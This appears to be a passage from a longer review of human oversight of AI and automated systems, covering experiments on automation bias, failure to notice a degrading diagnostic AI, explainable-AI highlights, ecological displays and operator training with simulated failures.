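When a model becomes less accurate over time, no alarm sounds, because measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that accuracy checks therefore suit periodic audits better than live monitoring. Averages can also hide a decline that affects only some patients. If a model's accuracy falls from 95 to 65 percent for a tenth of patients and stays at 95 percent for the rest, its overall accuracy falls only to 92 percent.

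### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A human reviewer can correct a model only where the reviewer is right and the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that this was true of 8.9 percent of items, so a reviewer who corrected all of these and never overruled a right answer would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Simply combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

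How much people's mistakes overlap with the AI's depends on the task. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research on breast screening in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. In a small pilot study, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI did poorly on seven of 30 cases and most radiologists were wrong on six, but only one case was difficult for both. That is about the overlap we would expect by chance if the AI and the radiologists made their mistakes independently.

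When people and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, it is also harder to measure how much the AI misleads them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined consultations in which the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis. Physicians who saw the suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for physicians who never saw it. The difference could be due to chance, and many of the first group's errors would probably have happened without the AI.

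### A heart-sound system that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when a model that has been working well begins to fail. They recruited 48 participants in Germany and call all of them physicians, but 37.5 percent were final-year medical students, 40 percent were supervised resident physicians and 23 percent were more experienced doctors.

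Each participant listened to 40 heart recordings through headphones, with two visual displays of the sound, and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had set its answers by hand so that it got worse with every block of ten recordings. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The others first classified the recording themselves and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

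| Block | AI accuracy | AI errors in ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses |

The researchers added another sign of malfunction in the last block, where the sound came from one recording and the image from another.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people judging the recordings unaided. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants accepted its wrong answer 42 percent of the time. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent (six people) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5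 percent said they had noticed.

The decline was harder to detect than it looks in the table. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could judge the AI only by how often it disagreed with them. Suppose a participant working alone is right 75 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. On average, they will disagree on about three recordings in ten when the AI is 90 percent accurate, four or five when it is 60 percent accurate, and five when it is 50 percent accurate. Even an AI that is 96 percent accurate has about a 10 percent chance of disagreeing with this participant on at least five of ten recordings.

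Deferring to the AI was also reasonable at first. If it really had been 96 percent accurate, it would have been right in eight out of nine disagreements with the same participant. The last block should have changed that view, because the participant would disagree with the AI on seven or eight recordings in ten. With a 96 percent accurate system, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

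Participants seem to have blamed themselves instead. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial answers fell as the AI got worse, although the answers were about as accurate as before. This drop was clear by the third block, one block before there was a clear drop in trust in the AI. Over the whole experiment, average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

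Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help people resist wrong answers, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap by itself could be due to chance. The results do not support judging first as a safeguard in this task, and they are only weak evidence that it does harm.

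The mismatch between sound and image occurred in the same block where the AI's accuracy was 0 percent, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The mismatch probably did not make the recordings much harder to judge, because unaided accuracy did not fall significantly in that block. A real malfunction might also develop more slowly or come and go, and doctors usually know much more about a patient than these participants did.

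Almost half the participants had no professional experience, though adjusting for experience did not change the results. Experience made a clearer difference in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggested the right category, but 46 percent when it suggested the wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

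### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

People also make decisions less accurate when they overrule a good system that is right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the American public to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair appeared for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the photographs again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time, or on 72 of the 78 pairs.

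Participants were right on 65.3 percent of pairs on their own and 78.9 percent with the system's help. They would have scored 92.3 percent by copying the system every time, so they must have rejected at least 1,349 of its correct answers, or about one in seven.

Participants also switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one in 138 of 774 decisions on the six pairs that it got wrong. They did so in 33 percent of cases when their first answer had been a guess and 7 percent when they had been sure of it. Hua and colleagues' figures imply that participants were initially right on no more than 57 percent of these pairs, so the system probably erred on pairs that people also judged less accurately. The researchers had chosen the six pairs from those that were most borderline for a real recognition program.

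A simple calculation shows why a reviewer rarely improves a very accurate system. Let r be the system's accuracy, k the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrules. The final accuracy is

r × (1 − o) + (1 − r) × k

This exceeds r only if

k ÷ o > r ÷ (1 − r)

When a system is right 92.3 percent of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if the share of its errors they correct (k) is at least 12 times the share of its right answers they overrule (o). A reviewer who corrects half the system's errors therefore lowers accuracy if they overrule more than about 4 percent of its right answers. Participants in the face-matching experiment overruled at least 14 percent, so they could not have been more accurate than the system even if they had corrected all its errors.

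In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on a range of safety-related tasks. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

### Wrong predictions beside the patient's data

The face-matching participants could not look at the photographs again, which may explain some of their errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had the evidence in front of them. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases, each with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10 without AI,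 with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI, so a loss of 100 percent means that they were no more concerned about the emergencies than about the other patients. A larger loss means that they were more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

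In this task, nurses working by themselves easily handled some cases that the AI did poorly on, so they were well placed to correct it. But when those cases came with a misleading prediction, the nurses consistently got them wrong. The AI's notes on the data made little difference when a prediction was also on the screen.

An average could easily hide this harm. If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, with effects in the middle of these ranges, the AI would improve the average result as long as it misled people in fewer than about 36 percent of cases, even though the patients in those cases would be worse off. The participants were mostly students reviewing cases remotely, whereas a nurse at the bedside would have other signs, such as the patient's colour or breathing.

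### Labels that seem to prove themselves

People may fail to detect a faulty AI even when they learn what happened to each patient, which should make the fault easier to notice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20 percent recovered if they did not. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

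The 105 physicians included in the final analysis gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own decisions helped create the false pattern. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" group had received the drug. To expose the error, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients in each group. Treating nearly everyone in one group also left few untreated patients for comparison. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise this.

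### Which misses people judge worst

People notice errors that are easy to see, but they may not judge the system by how often it is wrong. *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025) reports three experiments at TUD Dresden University of Technology, each with 33 people. Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Each image appeared beside a copy in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

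The table gives average ratings from the first experiment, except for the false alarms, which come from the second.

| What the AI did | Rating |
|---|---|
| Highlighted everyone | 95 |
| Highlighted everyone and also an object | 79 |
| Missed someone who was hard to see | 66 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 53 |

The position of the missed person affected the rating most. When the person was hard to see, the rating fell to 36 if they were on the track just ahead of the train, but was 82 if they were far away and clear of the track. Both other experiments showed the same pattern, even though participants had been told that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger.

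It makes sense for a railway to worry most about people on the track. But these ratings are a misleading measure of how often the detector fails, because missing someone in a safe place lowers its rating so little. A detector that cannot detect small, distant figures may also miss them on the track, where a fast train needs a long distance to stop.

Participants were also poor at judging how long an error lasted. They rated the AI higher when it missed someone in only two of the ten images, but they rated it as low for a miss in three images as for a miss in all ten. Some praised the AI for highlighting people they could not see themselves, even though they could not check whether those highlights were correct.

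### Independent evidence and visible errors

These tasks differ in the evidence people had apart from the AI's answer, and in how much work it took to see an error.

| Task | Evidence when the AI's answer was known | What it took to see an error |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | The recording, as often as they liked | A trained ear |
| Face matching | Only a memory of the photographs | Recalling two unfamiliar faces |
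| Intensive care cases | Vital signs and laboratory results | Interpreting several measurements together |
| Drug labels | Each patient's outcome | Comparing recovery rates over many patients |
| People near tracks | The original image | Looking for a person without a highlight |

People seem to need independent evidence to notice an AI's mistake, but having it is not enough. The nurses had good evidence and could interpret it correctly on their own, yet a wrong prediction still changed their judgement. On the railway images, a miss was usually obvious once someone compared the two pictures. The heart-sound participants had to weigh their own uncertain impression against an AI they believed was 96 percent accurate, so they had some reason to defer to it.

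A study of X-rays fits this pattern. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. A specialist can often point to a fracture on the image, which makes the AI's error easier to demonstrate than a misheard murmur. The count leaves out any errors that most of the radiologists also made, so it does not show what fraction of the AI's errors they caught.

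The comparison between tasks is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in other ways. In particular, the railway participants only had to judge the AI, while everyone else had to diagnose, identify or treat someone.

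## Do explanations of an AI's output help people find its errors?

People might catch more of an AI-driven monitor's errors if it showed which features led to each report. They could then check whether those features fit the report, as the tank's operator compares the level gauge with the flow meters. For example, if software reports a gun and highlights a student's hand, a person can look at what the hand is holding. Methods that show what a model's output is based on are called explainable AI. For images, the two main forms are highlighted regions and example images.

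### Highlighted regions and example images

Separate software can analyse a model to find the part of an image that most influenced its answer, then highlight that region, usually with a coloured heatmap or a box. Highlights can expose a model that responds to the wrong part of the image, such as a lung-cancer detector that reacts to a mark outside the lung. But they don't show which feature of the region influenced the answer. A highlight over the student's hand would look much the same whether the model had reacted to the shape of the object or the angle of the wrist.

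Example images can help a person judge an alert. The image that triggered the alert produces a pattern of activity inside the model, and software can search a collection for other images that produce a similar pattern. Whatever those images have in common is probably what the model used. If they all show handguns, the alert deserves more attention than if they show people holding phones at the same angle. But the person has to work out the common feature, and the images may share several.

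### Boxes on chocolate bars

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested highlighting in a simulated chocolate factory. In each of two experiments, 30 people looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, a message gave a simulated AI's verdict, either faulty or okay. In one part, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. Sometimes the AI correctly reported a fault but the box marked the wrong bar, an error that real highlighting software can also make.

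The second experiment used only small fractures, the hardest faults to see. Each person judged 150 pictures with the boxes available and 150 without.

| What the AI did | Pictures | Human errors without boxes | Human errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault, box on the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Detected the fault, box on the wrong bar | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault, so no box | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
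| Raised a false alarm, box on a good bar | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault, so no box | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

When the AI was right and the box was in the right place, people made far fewer errors than they did without boxes, and they answered in 1.2 seconds instead of 3.2. When the AI missed a fault, there was no box, and the difference in errors between the two conditions could be due to chance. An eye tracker showed that people looked at the missed fault in about 69 percent of these pictures in both conditions, so having boxes on other pictures did not seem to make them search less carefully.

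When the AI raised a false alarm, people answered a second faster with a box than without one, and were no less accurate. They spent 2.1 seconds searching the rest of the mould rather than 3.9, apparently because they saw that the marked bar was intact and concluded that the others were too. Müller and colleagues think the box helped because the chocolate was so uniform. Any irregularity was a fault, so a glance at the box was enough to dismiss a false alarm. In an X-ray or a suitcase, a box can draw attention to something ambiguous and make it look suspicious.

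The same shortcut failed when the box was on the wrong bar, because people again found nothing wrong inside it and often overruled the AI's correct verdict. They looked at the real fault in only 54 percent of these pictures, compared with 75 percent without boxes. That leaves 46 percent in which they didn't look at the fault, but they misjudged 54 percent, so some people must have looked at the fault and still called the chocolate okay.

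Across all the pictures, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because most of them were in the right place. The effects followed the same pattern but were smaller in the first experiment, which included easier faults. But two-thirds of the moulds were faulty. If only one in 100 were, an AI with the same hit and false-alarm rates would put about 97 percent of its boxes on moulds with no fault. People might then learn to ignore the boxes, or to look only inside them.

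### When highlights help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments and interview studies on highlighted regions. Of the 47 that compared people's performance with and without highlights, 55 percent found a benefit, 70 percent no effect and 30 percent harm. The percentages total more than 100 because many studies had mixed results.

How much highlights helped depended mainly on the task. They were most useful when people were judging the AI itself, especially when looking for bias. In two studies, for example, people who saw highlights were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale. Highlights did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, probably because the same parts of the animal were highlighted whether the answer was right or wrong.

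When people had to judge the image, highlights rarely helped, and the benefits came mainly when the AI was right. In one medical study, highlights improved diagnosis when a disease was present but led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. This is discouraging for operators, who usually have to judge one report at a time. Highlights may be more useful to a developer who tests a model on hundreds of images before anyone uses it.

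Müller also found that highlights combined with information about what the model had detected, such as example images, worked better than highlights alone in every study that compared them. However, researchers often design such studies to promote a new method. The overall evidence is uneven, since most participants were laypeople and almost half the studies reported no statistical tests.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested professionals and found clearer benefits. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected pictures of circuit boards using an AI quality score, and some of them also saw a heatmap. Those with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 86.4 percent for the others, and accepted 98.6 percent of its right answers, compared with 93.5 percent.

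In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved overall accuracy, but only because the radiologists accepted more of the AI's right answers (82.1 percent with heatmaps, 72.4 percent without). They overruled slightly fewer of its wrong answers (50.8 percent with heatmaps, 57.7 percent without). One likely reason the results differed between the two experiments is that the factory workers always had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, so they could compare the highlighted spot with what should have been there. A radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion.

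### Example images of railway trespassers

Example images should make it easier to see when a model relies on an irrelevant feature. Suppose a model is trained to recognise danger on a railway using photographs mostly taken at one crossing. It may learn to recognise the crossing instead, and could then miss someone on the tracks elsewhere. Its example images would keep showing the same background, which should lead anyone looking at them to suspect a problem.

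Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether explanations of an AI's output help people find its errors. They showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and five example images. Features the AI had used were the same in all the examples as in the original picture, while features it had ignored varied. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

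| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People sensibly preferred an AI that used distance, direction and action. They should also have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same, but they did not. Of the 59 people, 40 hardly distinguished between the same background and a varied one, 14 preferred the same background, and only five preferred a varied one. When the examples varied in distance from the tracks, people gave higher ratings if the background matched, even though that combination suggests the model has learned to recognise the place instead of the danger.

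A training video had warned participants that examples that were too similar raised doubts about whether the AI would recognise other situations. Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the hard question of what the AI had learned with the easier one of whether the pictures showed what matters for danger. They ignored the background because it doesn't matter for danger. People made a similar substitution when they rated person-detection software partly by how much danger the missed person was in. Participants may also have wanted some other feature of the examples to match when the distance did not.

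An earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), also suggested that people prefer close matches. Its 33 participants gave a similar AI an average rating of 62.8 points when the examples matched closely. The rating fell to 54.8 when the examples kept the person's position relative to the tracks but showed various activities, even though this could mean that the AI had learned that standing on the tracks is as dangerous as walking on them. The rating was about the same, 56.6, when the examples all showed the same wrong activity.

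The wording of the question may explain part of these results. The researchers asked "How well has the AI done its job?", which may have led people to judge only the picture in front of them, where relying on the background does no harm. They might have been more critical if asked whether the AI would work at another station. The participants were also not railway or AI experts. But an exact repetition of the background is easy to see, and a real model's bias, such as a preference for sunny weather, could be much subtler.

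### Explanations that make errors convincing

An explanation gives people a reason to accept a report, and it can be just as persuasive when the report is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice 74.6 percent of the time with written explanations and 69.9 percent without. But they overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without (40.0 percent). In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions relied more on the right ones than the wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so decisions were no more accurate on average.

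Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose. An operator who feels surer of a report is probably less inclined to look for other evidence.

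*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations can still help if they make the answer easy to verify. Its example is an AI that reports whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI draws the path, the person only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the tasks, which could have influenced their choices.

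Checking an explanation can often prove one answer but not its opposite. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's solution is wrong, but there may still be another way through the maze. In the chocolate factory, a fracture inside the box proved that the mould was faulty, but an intact bar there didn't show that the other 80 were intact. People took an intact bar as proof too, which explains why a box on the wrong bar did so much harm. On the tank, an alarm would be easier to verify if it displayed the two flow readings as well as highlighting the level trace.

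### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's answer, and plausible if it seems convincing to a person. It can be either one without the other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing faithfulness by checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Suppose a model's explanation for a gun alert is the shape of a barrel. An observer would expect no alert if the person held a phone with their hand in the same position. If the alert still occurs, the explanation was probably not faithful.

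A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in it. The model may have relied on those words, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. An unfaithful explanation can do more damage if plausible, because it hides the real basis of the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites research in which language models explained their own answers, and people often found the explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

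Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A path that gets through the maze is correct however the AI found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether a model will work in a new place, because that depends on which information the model uses.

Results are mixed on how much incorrect explanations harm people's performance. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate in some studies. In a task on architectural styles, people who had received incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked without the AI. Other studies found no clear link between an explanation's measured correctness and people's performance, in some cases perhaps because people could solve the task from the picture alone.

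A heatmap can look plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites tests in which some heatmaps barely changed after researchers replaced the model's learned values with random ones, so those heatmaps could hardly have reflected what the model had learned. The study itself found that heatmaps changed when X-ray models moved to a new hospital, but they did not show which individual answers were wrong. The link between plausible heatmaps and correct answers varied by hospital, and for one type of model it reversed. A doctor who had learned to trust plausible heatmaps at one hospital could therefore be misled at another.

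For some models, the class activation map, a common type of heatmap, is an exact rearrangement of the score that produced the answer, so it can't provide independent evidence that the answer is right.

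## Which displays, training and procedures help operators find faults?

Highlights and example images show what a model's answer depends on. Operators of ordinary sensor systems often have a different problem, which is that they have the readings they need but the screen doesn't show how those readings should be related. Better displays, training and checking procedures can all help, though much of the evidence comes from studies of students and every remedy has drawbacks.

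### Ecological interfaces

An ecological interface shows graphically the physical relations that govern a process, so operators can see when a faulty reading violates one of them. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced the approach to make industrial plants safer by helping operators handle unfamiliar problems that no rule covers. Sensor failures are often problems of this kind.

On a display for the tank, a designer could draw the inflow as a horizontal bar above the water and the outflow as a bar below it, then join the right-hand ends of the bars with a line. Equal flows make the line vertical. When 10 litres a second flow in and 8 flow out, the line leans, and the level should be rising. If the level gauge has stuck, the operator sees a leaning line beside a level that doesn't move. An ordinary panel gives the same three readings, but the operator has to remember how the flows affect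 the level and subtract one flow from the other.

Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sets out two opposing predictions about such displays. They might expose faulty sensors because the operator can see a broken relation, or they might hide them because the picture is so easy to read that people may confuse it with the plant itself.

Which prediction is right probably depends on the sensors. If a tank has no inlet meter, the software calculates the inflow from the level gauge, so the leaning line and the rising level would agree even while the gauge drifted. Reising and Sanderson tested this kind of problem with a simulated pasteurising plant. According to Bijsterbosch's summary, people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display and a full set of sensors. The title of Reising and Sanderson's 2004 paper states that minimal instrumentation may compromise diagnosis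 with such a display. Noisy sensors seem to be less of a problem. Bijsterbosch counts a 2013 study of sensor noise by St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente among those in which ecological displays did at least as well as conventional ones.

Even with enough sensors, the display contains only the relations its designer thought of. The tank's drawing shows the outlet as the only way for water to leave. If the tank leaks, the drawing will show a conflict, but the conflict will look like a faulty gauge or flow meter unless the operator remembers that leaks are possible.

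### An air-traffic experiment in Delft

Bijsterbosch tested an ecological display for air traffic control with 16 students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, none of them working controllers. The display is a diagram around a selected aircraft. For each other aircraft, a triangle covers every combination of speed and heading that would bring the selected aircraft within five nautical miles of it. The triangle is wider when the other aircraft is nearer.

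The diagram used the positions that aircraft broadcast, while the main traffic picture used radar. In some scenarios one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles from its true one, so the diagram and the radar picture did not match. Software proposed instructions based on the diagram, and in these scenarios three of the four would have steered an aircraft into a conflict. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each instruction before the software carried it out.

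All 16 participants had the diagram, and eight could also point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle, or click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it. The experiment therefore tested these links between aircraft and triangles, not ecological displays in general.

Participants with the links identified the faulty aircraft significantly more often, in both orderly and disorderly traffic. Those without them often noticed that something was wrong but had more trouble working out which aircraft was responsible, so the links helped more with isolating the fault than with detecting it. They helped most in disorderly traffic, where many triangles overlapped.

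The links did not clearly lead to better decisions. Participants who had them rejected more of the wrong instructions, but the difference could be due to chance, and both groups accepted many wrong instructions. Participants with the links also took longer to respond, though this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Their workload ratings were no higher. Some participants also intervened needlessly. After meeting a sensor failure early on, they became reluctant to accept the software's advice, even in scenarios where nothing was wrong.

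A display can also be physically correct and still make an error hard to see. At 15 nautical miles, an aircraft's triangle is about 39 degrees wide. If a false position puts the aircraft 7.5 miles farther away, the triangle narrows to 26 degrees, which is easy to notice. At 45 miles, the same error narrows it only from 13 degrees to 11. Bijsterbosch found that people could hardly ever see errors at long range, and so used conflicts less than a minute from a loss of separation. Operators may be able to see a fault on this display only when they have little time left to deal with it.

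### Readings that form one shape

Some displays combine several readings into a single shape, such as a polygon with one corner for each reading. The polygon is regular when every reading is normal and becomes lopsided when one is abnormal. Designers call this symmetry an emergent feature because it belongs to the whole shape, not to any single reading. People can notice a lopsided polygon at a glance, without reading any numbers.

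A polygon display can expose faulty sensor reports only if its corners show quantities that should be equal. If each corner instead shows how far a reading is from its normal value, a real overfill will distort the shape, as a bad sensor would.

The tank's level gauge, flow meters and pressure sensor each give an estimate of how fast the water is rising. A designer could plot each estimate on its own spoke, with zero at the midpoint, and join the three points into a triangle.

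| What happens | What the triangle does |
|---|---|
| The tank fills faster | Grows but stays regular |
| The level gauge sticks while the tank fills | The level corner stays at zero while the others move out |
| The inflow meter reads too high, or the tank leaks | The flow corner sticks out |
| All three estimates are too high by the same amount | Grows but stays regular |

The triangle's size shows what the process is doing, and its shape shows whether the readings are consistent. Faults that the residuals don't reveal can't be seen in the drawing either.

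### Showing what the automation is doing

Agent transparency means showing operators what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. Results were mixed but favoured transparency overall. It helped most when people had to judge an automated proposal or supervise a system they could take over. In several experiments, people using more transparent systems accepted more of the right proposals, rejected more of the wrong ones, or both. Workload rose in only two studies, although people in one experiment took longer to respond.

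Twelve of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the task. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers. Of the other two, one used airline pilots and one used licensed nuclear operators.

The nuclear study, by Skraaning and Jamieson, is the most useful one here because operators detected deviations better with some displays of the automation's activity and worse with others. In two experiments, the displays showed this activity next to the equipment being controlled, along with other feedback. Operators found the task less complex, and this level of transparency was associated with faster responses and better detection of process deviations. In a third experiment, one automated system ran the whole plant and separate displays listed its actions. Operators with those displays detected fewer process deviations and checked the plant's information less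 often.

One possible reason is that operators who read about a valve beside the valve's own readings could compare the two, while the separate displays distracted operators from the plant. But the automation also did much more in the third experiment, so the position of the information may not be the cause. Detailed information about what the automation is doing cannot replace evidence about the plant, because if the automation is acting on a stuck gauge, even a perfectly transparent display will show it responding sensibly to a false level reading.

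### Information through touch

Operators who have too much to look at might notice more if they received some information through touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 postgraduates and research staff monitor simulated cars and drones as other vehicles converged on them. Participants used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching vehicle, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the cameras alone, and their workload was about the same.

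These ratings measure how aware people felt, not whether they detected more hazards. The vest also never gave a false signal. People who had only the vest, with the screens turned off, rated their awareness higher than people who had only the cameras. The vest-only group couldn't check whether a vibration was correct, so their higher ratings may be as much a reason for caution about the vest as a reason to use it.

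Touch has a better-supported use in aircraft, where an autopilot can hide a fault by correcting for it. In February 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot countered the resulting roll. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The autopilot's growing correction was a sign of the problem, and a pilot can feel such a correction if the autopilot moves the cockpit controls.

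In *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, Van den Eijkel (2023) gave 20 licensed airline pilots an engine failure and a build-up of ice in a simulator. Pilots who rested their hands on the controls noticed these problems significantly sooner. Flying by hand made no significant difference to how quickly they detected the engine failure, probably because manual control gives clearer cues but also takes more effort. The more attentive pilots may also have been more likely to keep their hands on the controls. But the habit takes almost no effort, and it gives pilots evidence that the instruments may not make obvious.

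### Training with failures

Operators often practise with an automated aid that works perfectly, and are warned that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this warning alone with the warning plus practice in which the aid did fail. They used AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, and analysed results from 23 engineering students. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure they knew about these failures.

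In the test that followed, the aid announced and diagnosed nine faults correctly. It later missed one fault, diagnosed two correctly, missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Error in the test | Had experienced misses | Had only been told |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

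Students who had practiced with misses did much better on the first unannounced fault. By the second, the other students had experienced a miss themselves and did almost as well. They had therefore learned the same lesson from a real miss, but in a power plant the first miss could cause an accident.

The training did not help students detect the wrong diagnosis. Students in both groups opened only about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and most of those who followed the wrong one had not checked it fully. However, one in five of those who followed it had opened every reading that contradicted it. Some AutoCAMS students in the other experiments also looked at the evidence but missed what it showed.

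An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the opposite pattern. In that experiment, the aid gave some wrong diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who experienced these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that the aid could fail, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so operators who need to catch both misses and wrong diagnoses should practise with both. In the experiment with three displays of different reliability, by contrast, people divided their attention about equally among the displays. Those participants had to discover the differences in reliability while doing the task, whereas the AutoCAMS students received feedback on specific failures.

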